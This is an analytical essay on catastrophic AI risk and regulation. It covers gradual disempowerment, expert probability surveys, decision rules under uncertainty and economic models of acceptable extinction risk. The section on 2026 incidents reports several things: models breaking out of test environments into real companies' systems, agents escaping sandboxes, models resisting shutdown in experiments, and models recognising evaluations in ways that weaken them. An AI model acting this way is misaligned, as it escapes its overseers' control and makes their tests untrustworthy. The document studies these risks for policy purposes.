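The five questions examine one harm at a time, but harms that each look correctable might add up to one that can't be corrected. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way without any AI system seizing power.

They first argue that economies and governments serve people partly because both depend on people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending, which mostly comes from those wages, is around 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, companies could prosper without human workers and perhaps without many human customers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

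People might notice this and still fail to stop it. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it harder to pass laws to slow automation. GDP could rise throughout, so the usual signs of economic trouble would be missing. By the time most people wanted to reverse course, they might no longer have the economic and political power to do so.

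*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related scenario in which smaller disruptions weaken society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. A safer AI model would not be enough to prevent this. Much of the work would be managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the people who would interpret what was happening, organize and fight back. He finds it implausible that a society would slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition.

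Institutions have begun to respond to job losses. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US, a retraining nonprofit, started with more than $500 million and has partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. But Edlich and Slok estimate that workers in the most exposed occupations are losing $28 billion in income a year, more than fifty times that sum. The group also depends partly on companies that sell AI, whose interests may differ from those of the workers it aims to help.

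Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause sudden and severe social conflict, so his objection is a better reason to expect a turbulent path than a safe one. He and Kulveit's group differ most on whether people will resist while they still have the power to succeed. A sustained fall in workers' share of income would be some evidence for Kulveit's group, and governments could watch for it. It would be a more useful warning sign than GDP, which might look healthy until the end.

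### Whether AI is a normal technology

Kapoor and Narayanan's case against heavy restrictions relies on societies having time to adapt. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform the world, but over decades.

The argument distinguishes between the invention of an AI method, the products companies build with it, and the spread of those products through society. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay illustrate this with programming. Language models are the invention, and AI code editors are the product. Some individuals already use them to create simple apps, but software that adapts deeply to each person would come later. A better model can arrive overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to buy a product, train its staff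 and change its procedures. Narayanan told O'Reilly that people adopt technology only as fast as they can change their behavior. If he is right, most mistakes will appear while few people depend on the technology, and regulators can correct them before they spread.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that they had never based their thesis on models being weak. They found it strange that some readers had warmed to it because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They think the main limits on AI's power come from the institutions and physical world around the systems. The much stronger models of 2026 therefore do not refute the thesis by themselves, although its proponents accept that they may eventually have to revise it.

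*AI is not normal technology* replies that AI may differ from past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. The normal-technology thesis is also a weak argument against laws on present harms. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the thesis does not extend to rules on deepfakes or job displacement, for example.

Driverless cars fit the thesis best. Waymo tested its cars on freeways for years before it took passengers there in November 2025, and a state agency could restrict them within a week of a failure. Employment fits less well because the effects on new graduates appeared within four years of ChatGPT's release rather than over decades. These effects are still gradual enough for governments to respond.

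Software flaws are harder to reconcile with the thesis. A hacker can use a new model the day it comes out, while a bank has to patch old systems that its customers rely on constantly. Slow adoption therefore delays the defense more than the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in this kind of defense, but the November outages suggest that institutions can't always speed it up safely.

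The speed at which the rest of society adopts AI matters little for biological weapons, because one group with access to a capable model might be enough to cause the harm. That group would still need materials and laboratory skills, which gives governments other places to intervene. Loss of control could also happen before a model spreads, since the Hugging Face incident began in a test. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that an escaped system would still need money, computers and access that people control. The protection this offers depends on how capable the system is and how much of that access people have already given to AI.

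## Judging the probability of catastrophe when experts disagree

Regulators can't count on repairing the damage from a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, so how strictly to regulate each risk depends partly on how likely it is. Governments can't estimate that probability from a record of past extinctions, so they have to rely on expert opinion, forecasts and the behavior of current models.

### What experts estimate

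In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It put differently worded questions about extinction to different parts of the sample. In the most general version, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

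The mean is three times the median because a sizeable minority gave high answers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

One version of the question asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Its median was 10%, double the figure for AI causing the same outcome in any way, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific mechanism seems to have raised the estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasizes that the other medians were all 5% and treats the finding as robust. The survey is good evidence that the typical researcher did not consider the risk negligible, but a government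 can't use it to determine whether the right figure is 5% or 10%.

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who did may have been more or less worried than the rest. Who chooses to answer can greatly affect the results. When researchers put a similar question to the audience of a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5% before the event started. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays another complaint, that attention to speculative scenarios distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights, but this is an objection to the topic more than to the numbers.

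Forecasters with good track records are much less worried than AI experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had been unusually good at predicting short-term events. The institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The participants debated for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments, but their forecasts hardly converged.

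Both groups underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This miss weakens the case for trusting superforecasters on AI because of their record on other topics, although someone who underestimates AI's capabilities could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

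| Who estimated | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
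| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |

The Metaculus figure comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where AI accounts for about 3 percentage points of a 5% total risk from all causes.

Individual estimates vary even more. A list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) runs from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. The estimates do not all refer to the same event. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Amodei's 10–25% is for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include disasters that most people would survive.

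Experts may disagree partly because they have read different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Many had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, and only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all benefit from acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This is a reason to give somewhat less weight to confident dismissals by people who don't know the arguments. But the people who study the arguments are often those who already found them persuasive, so their higher estimates may partly reflect who entered the field.

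### Forecasts of how soon

The AI Futures Project's newest forecasts cover when AI will reach certain abilities and don't include odds of catastrophe. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

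The main evidence Lifland and colleagues give is an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been below 4%.

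A miss this large is a reason to distrust the group's models, though the group erred by expecting too little. The new forecast also relies heavily on a single uncertain estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

These dates matter because a government needs to know the *hazard*, the chance per month or year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the total probability is 5%. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is a hazard of about 0.07% a year, so the risk during the two years a government might take to pass a law would be about 0.14%. If the same 5% were spread over only the next three years, the hazard would be about 1.7% a year and the risk during those two years would be about 3.4%. Someone who accepts the survey's median but expects any catastrophe to come sooner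 could therefore be far more worried about delay than the researchers surveyed.

A few people think the danger is close. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and also discusses the many skeptics. At the other extreme, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* (Chen, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the probability that the world ends in 2030 at 0%. Huang's company sells the chips that a strict rule might restrict, and nobody has evidence that could justify a zero.

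### What the scientific panels conclude

Neither of the two main international assessments of AI settles on a probability of catastrophe. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, found that opinion on the risk of human extinction varies (Milmo, 2025, *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*).

In 2025 the United Nations set up a panel of 40 experts, whose *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The report describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said in a press release (United Nations, 2026) that science "currently cannot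 guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which would be true whether the probability of such harm were 0.1% or 50%.

In September, several panel members criticized how some people in the industry talk about these risks. A former Anthropic employee had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, responded that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, objected to treating AI risk as either existential or unimportant. Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

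The UN experts objected to a tone and to unwarranted certainty, but they did not refute "doomsday" claims about AI, although the title of Chen's article says they did. Hürriyet Daily News quoted no one calling the risk small. Ressa had said in July that the risks to "our species" were too high, and Bengio had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20% in 2023.

### What the 2026 incidents add

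Several AI models entered real organizations' systems during tests in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models did so during cybersecurity exercises. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

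The incidents are strong evidence that leading companies can fail to contain their models. At least three companies made such mistakes, and the models were capable enough to do real damage once connected. Anthropic also judged that its models had behaved badly by discounting signs that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. This is moderate evidence that a model may cause harm while trying to do what it was asked.

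These cases are only weak evidence that an AI would seek power for itself. Testers had asked the models to hack something, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The Hugging Face incident is more worrying in this respect because OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments, but people regained control. We also can't calculate a rate from these cases, because outsiders don't know how many tests the companies ran without trouble.

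Laboratory experiments have produced behavior closer to what people fear. According to the United Nations panel, AI systems in such experiments have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design these experiments to provoke bad behavior, so the results show that it is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Models increasingly recognize tests, which makes it harder to learn about the risk by testing each new model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

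An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A safe model passes an evaluation 99% of the time, while a dangerous one that doesn't recognize the test passes 20% of the time. If a dangerous model would never recognize the test, a pass lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. But if a dangerous model would recognize the test 96% of the time and always behave well when it did, it would pass almost 97% of the time, nearly as often as a safe one. A pass would then lower the probability only from 10% to 9.8%.

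The real finding doesn't show that things are this bad, because the institute measured how often the model suspected a test, and a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. How often the model suspects a test in ordinary use also matters. If it nearly always does, that suspicion may make it behave well in both settings. Evaluators need to compare the model's behavior when it does and doesn't suspect a test, but a model that is suspicious 96% of the time gives them few cases of the second kind.

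Test awareness doesn't raise the probability of catastrophe much by itself, since a harmless model could have it too, but it does make good test results less reassuring. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in one deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That could be a large improvement in safety, but the newer model also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

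### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should give no weight to estimates like those in the surveys. They consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction and reject all three.

An insurer estimates the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no comparable set of past AI catastrophes. A physicist can sometimes calculate the probability of an event that has never happened from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which can be informative if the person has a record of good predictions of a similar kind, but nobody can build a record of predicting human extinction.

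Success on other questions also wouldn't show who is good at estimating very small probabilities. Forecasters are often judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. Suppose that certain events each have a true probability of 0.01%, and a forecaster always says 1%. This hundredfold exaggeration worsens the forecaster's expected score by only about 0.0001. For comparison, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Detecting the exaggeration could take many thousands of resolved questions.

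Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. They also appeal to a principle of political legitimacy, that a state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

The law professor Tokson (2024) replied in the Lawfare article *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater but doesn't think it is different in kind.

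Tokson also thinks people can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that developers build AI far more capable than people, that such an AI's goals would conflict with ours, and that the conflict would wipe us out. Each of these events has partial precedents. AI already beats people in many narrow domains, existing systems have pursued goals their designers didn't intend, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

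This method makes the reasoning easier to criticize but does little to narrow the answer. If reasonable people give each of the three parts a probability anywhere between 10% and 90%, the product can be anything from 0.1% to 73%. The precedents are also disputable. For example, humans were never designed to serve the species they wiped out, whereas developers at least try to make AI serve people.

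Tokson overstates the expert consensus when he writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. On most of the survey's questions, a minority did. But his central point doesn't depend on the survey. A regulator who waits for a reliable probability is also making a decision, which amounts to treating the probability as low enough to ignore. The objection to using "5%" as though it were a measurement applies equally to treating the probability as zero.

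Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a policy that makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe exceeds a particular figure. It is much weaker against measures that would be worthwhile whether the probability is 0.4% or 16%. Which measures qualify depends on how a government makes decisions when it doesn't trust the probability.

### Four decision rules

In this example, a government can adopt light rules, license frontier models or ban their further development. AI will turn out to be either controllable or dangerous. The payoffs in the table are invented and measure how good each outcome is for society. Light rules do best if AI is controllable and terribly if it isn't. Licensing gives up some of the benefits but prevents most of the damage, while a ban gives up all the benefits and prevents all the damage.

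| Choice | If AI is controllable | If AI is dangerous | Worst result | Largest regret | Expected value at 1% danger | Expected value at 5% danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 89 | 45 |
| Licensing | 80 | −60 | −60 | 60 | 78.6 | 73 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The *expected value* of a policy is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that AI is dangerous, light rules are worth 100 − 1,100p and licensing is worth 80 − 140p. Light rules are best if p is below about 2.1%, licensing is best between about 2.1% and 57%, and a ban is best above 57%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is below the 2.1% threshold and the AI experts' estimate of 3% is above it, so in this example the choice between light rules and licensing depends on whose estimate is used.

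A government that mostly trusts the low estimates may still end up above the threshold. If it gives three-quarters of its weight to an estimate of 0.4% and a quarter to one of 16%, the average is 4.3%. Anyone using expected value can reach a very low figure only by giving the worried experts almost no weight.

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst result is the least bad. It needs no probabilities, so Tokson recommends it for nontrivial risks of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. It selects the ban here, and would still do so if the chance of danger were one in a trillion, or if a ban meant giving up a million points of benefit instead of a hundred. Tokson's condition that the risk be nontrivial rules out the one-in-a-trillion case, but applying it requires a rough estimate of probability. The condition doesn't help with the million-point case, because maximin ignores the benefit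 a ban gives up if AI is controllable.

*Minimax regret* takes the lost benefits into account. Regret is the difference between what a government gets and the best it could have got in the same circumstances. If AI is controllable, a government that banned it has a regret of 100 points. If AI is dangerous, a government that chose licensing has a regret of 60 points, and one that chose light rules has a regret of 1,000. Licensing has the smallest maximum regret, so a government following this rule would choose it, again without using probabilities.

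Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who formerly headed the White House office that reviews regulations, proposed an *Anti-Catastrophe Principle* in *Laws of Fear* (2005). It applies when the worst cases are catastrophic and regulators can't assign probabilities to them. Under the principle, regulators should compare how bad the worst case is under each option with the burden of avoiding it. If one option's worst case is much worse than another's, they should avoid it unless doing so would be extraordinarily burdensome. They should also prefer the cheapest effective measure and watch for new dangers it creates.

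Moving from light rules to licensing improves the worst result by 940 points and lowers the result by 20 if AI is controllable, so Sunstein's principle clearly supports it. Moving from licensing to a ban improves the worst result by only another 60 and lowers the result by a further 80 if AI is controllable, so the principle doesn't require it. Sunstein's principle and minimax regret therefore both favor licensing in this example.

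Minimax regret and Sunstein's principle can give different answers if licensing is less effective. Suppose licensing left a loss of 150 instead of 60 if AI were dangerous. Minimax regret would then favor the ban, whose maximum regret is still 100. Under Sunstein's principle, the government would have to judge whether giving up the remaining benefits of frontier AI was extraordinarily burdensome, because Sunstein doesn't set a numerical threshold. This makes the principle more sensible than maximin in extreme cases but less useful for settling disputes, since opponents of a rule will call its burden extraordinary.

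At a 1% probability of danger, expected value favors light rules, maximin favors a ban, and the other two rules favor licensing. Changing the payoffs would change some of these answers. Licensing does well because the table assumes that it removes 94% of the loss while giving up a fifth of the benefit. If real licensing mostly added paperwork and did little to reduce the loss, none of the four rules would favor it.

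### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found that expected value can break down altogether when catastrophes are possible and data are scarce. He was studying climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) considers how much consumption society should give up today for one more guaranteed unit in the future. In a standard model, the answer is

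β · E[(C₁/C₀)^(−γ)]

Here C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is uncertain future consumption. E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability, and β is a discount for having to wait. The number γ measures how much more an extra unit of consumption matters to people who have less. If γ is 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much after consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much after it falls to a hundredth.

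Each further tenfold fall therefore makes the extra unit 100 times more valuable, so the average stays finite only if each such fall is more than 100 times less likely than the one before. Weitzman showed that this condition can fail when people have to learn about a risk from limited data, because they have to allow for the possibility that outcomes vary much more than the data suggest. The probability of extreme outcomes then declines slowly (a "fat tail"). The average becomes infinite, and the model implies that society should give up almost anything today to protect itself. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*.

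The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result depends on special assumptions: the tail of the probability distribution must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that people would pay any price to remove the tiniest chance of total ruin. But people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road, and they spend very little on deflecting asteroids.

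Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that the expected loss from a fat-tailed risk is no longer infinite once the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. A fat tail then doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. Ian Martin and Pindyck added in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that societies face several possible catastrophes at once. A government can't give up nearly everything to prevent each one, and the case for preventing one depends on what it spends on the others.

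Weitzman did not think society should spend everything on climate policy. He capped the possible loss and found that the answer could depend heavily on where he set the cap. Assumptions about extreme cases that nobody has observed may therefore largely determine the result of an expected-value calculation.

This lesson applies to AI even more than to climate change, because there is less relevant data. The infinite answer is harder to apply to AI. If a government puts any finite value on humanity's survival, extinction is a very large but limited loss, and a small enough probability of it would not justify a costly rule. Economists who weigh economic growth from AI against its risks therefore have to choose such a value.

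### Precaution against regulation

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They derive this from states' duty to protect the right to life and from the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They take the principle to mean that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences.

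Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the principle. Even if Druzin and colleagues are right about the duty, it would only require states to take some action, and states could disagree about whether a reporting law was enough. But a state could no longer defend doing nothing merely by pointing out that the evidence was incomplete.

Sunstein objects to the precautionary principle because regulation creates risks too. If the principle forbids any action that might cause serious harm, it forbids both releasing a powerful AI model and delaying it, and so gives no guidance. The two main versions of this objection for AI are that people die because of delay and that delay may give a less careful developer the lead.

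**Delaying advanced AI could lead to more deaths.** About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to roughly 600,000 more deaths. These deaths would be harder to see than deaths in a catastrophe, because nobody would know which patients would have lived if a medicine had arrived sooner. Politicians may therefore give them too little weight.

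One reply is that a rule on frontier models need not delay most of the medical AI that already works. The United Nations panel finds the clearest health benefits in systems built for one task, such as a program that has screened over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness. The panel also notes that such diagnostic systems fit existing medical regulation. A government could leave them alone while restricting the most capable general-purpose models. But this reply only partly succeeds, because general-purpose agents are now also speeding up scientific research, and a strict rule would delay some of those discoveries.

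A second reply compares the lives at stake on each side. A year's delay that lowered the probability of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save, on average, about 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. That is slightly more than the number of lives the delay is assumed to lose, even without counting future generations. This argument works only if the delay makes AI safer. If companies spent the year waiting, or if a rule stopped safety research along with other AI work, people would lose the benefits and face the same danger later.

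**A less careful developer may take the lead.** If a government slows its own companies, a foreign rival or a secret project may build the dangerous system instead, with fewer precautions. In the payoff table, the ban would then no longer guarantee zero. If its worst case were also −1,000, it would rank no higher than light rules under maximin, and licensing would rank first unless it also drove development elsewhere. In that case, all three options would have the same worst case and maximin would rank them equally.

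This objection assumes that the current leaders are substantially more careful than their rivals. The 2026 incidents are some evidence against this, since they happened at four of the leading American companies, including ones that publicly emphasize safety. The lead may also be hard to keep. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon built an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself. A race could then produce the dangerous system sooner without ensuring that the more careful side controls it.

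How much a strict rule would help a rival also depends on how far behind the rival is. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. That lead might let the United States slow down for a few months and stay ahead, but probably not for several years. The objection is therefore much stronger against a long ban in one country than against a short delay or a rule that its main rivals also accept.

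## Weighing economic gains against the risk of extinction

Economists put a finite price on survival by looking at what people give up to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. US agencies use about $10 million per life saved when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

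Several researchers have applied this reasoning to AI, and the extinction risk they find acceptable ranges from almost zero to 97%. Most of the difference comes from a few assumptions about how much people gain from wealth, longer lives and waiting.

### How long to run a risky AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, final version 2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones models an AI that raises economic growth to a rate g but carries a hazard d of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run the AI.

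After T years, the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT), and consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Let u(c) be the utility, or satisfaction, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Society wants to maximize

e^(−dT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Running the AI a little longer raises consumption at the rate g · c. This adds utility at the rate g · c · u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption. But it also creates a hazard d of losing u(c) altogether. Society should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, so that g · c · u′(c) = d · u(c). Dividing both sides by d · c · u′(c) gives the stopping condition:

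u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose g is 10% and d is 1%, so g/d is 10. Society should then run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from six years of consumption to ten. How long that takes depends on *relative risk aversion*, the γ in Weitzman's formula. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and each doubling of consumption adds the same utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

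With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For it to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must therefore grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, over which the cumulative risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

With a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, counting today's consumption as 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. This takes 4.5 years, with a cumulative risk of about 4%. These results match Jones's own table:

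| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI use if d = 1% | Growth in consumption | Cumulative extinction risk | Years of AI use if d = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

The answer changes so much because people with a risk aversion of 2 benefit only slightly from another 10% of consumption once they are comfortable, but would still lose everything in a catastrophe. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, so accepting the risk remains worthwhile for much longer.

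The last column shows how much the result depends on the hazard, d. If d is 2%, g/d is 5, which is below today's value of 6, so society should never start. The cutoff is a hazard of about 1.7% a year (10% divided by 6), whatever the risk aversion. Expert estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two, so a government can't use this model alone to decide whether to go ahead.

People's choices would also depend on their incomes. With a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept only about 0.8%. Governments of rich and poor countries could therefore disagree about a treaty even if they agreed on how large the risk was.

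Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and that people then keep the new standard of living forever. The "40 years" is therefore an amount of AI use rather than a schedule, and the model can't show what a government would gain by waiting a year.

### If AI also extends life

In a second model, Jones compares never adopting an advanced AI with adopting it at a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the largest risk that society should accept in return for different benefits.

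| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lifespans of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction. Utility in this case can never exceed 7, and the average American already has 6, so a person choosing between today's standard of living forever and a gamble on infinite wealth would accept a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually deliver much of the same gain without the gamble, which halves the acceptable risk.

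Longer life raises the acceptable risk of extinction much more than greater wealth does, because a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. The case for accepting danger from AI therefore depends more on medical progress than on economic growth.

Jones acknowledges that in his calculation, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, since nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. On that view, the acceptable risk is lower than the table shows.

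### How much to spend on safety

If society is going to develop AI anyway, spending money to make it safer can still be worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the standard value of a life, $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000).

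A government also has to consider how much its spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over the next decade is 1%. At most half of that risk can be removed, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

When Jones changes one assumption at a time, the best level of spending ranges from 5.9% of GDP, if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, to 29.5%, if society also counts a future generation as large as today's population. In 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

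Jones compares these figures with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a death risk of around 0.3%. He adds that few people think 4% was ideal, so the comparison mainly shows that sacrifices of this size are possible.

Optimal spending is zero when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. With Jones's other assumptions unchanged, his equation gives zero spending if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is 0.05% per decade, which would justify no spending. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is about 0.4% per decade, which would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP.

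The weakest part of the calculation is the effect of spending, which Jones assumes because nobody has measured it. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion, thousands of times more. The first extra billions might help a great deal, but there may not be enough skilled researchers or good ideas to use hundreds of billions well.

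### A planner who accepts almost no risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner find a much lower tolerance for extinction risk in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and an AI that takes over the economy and raises growth to 30% a year. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, compared with 45% under logarithmic utility.

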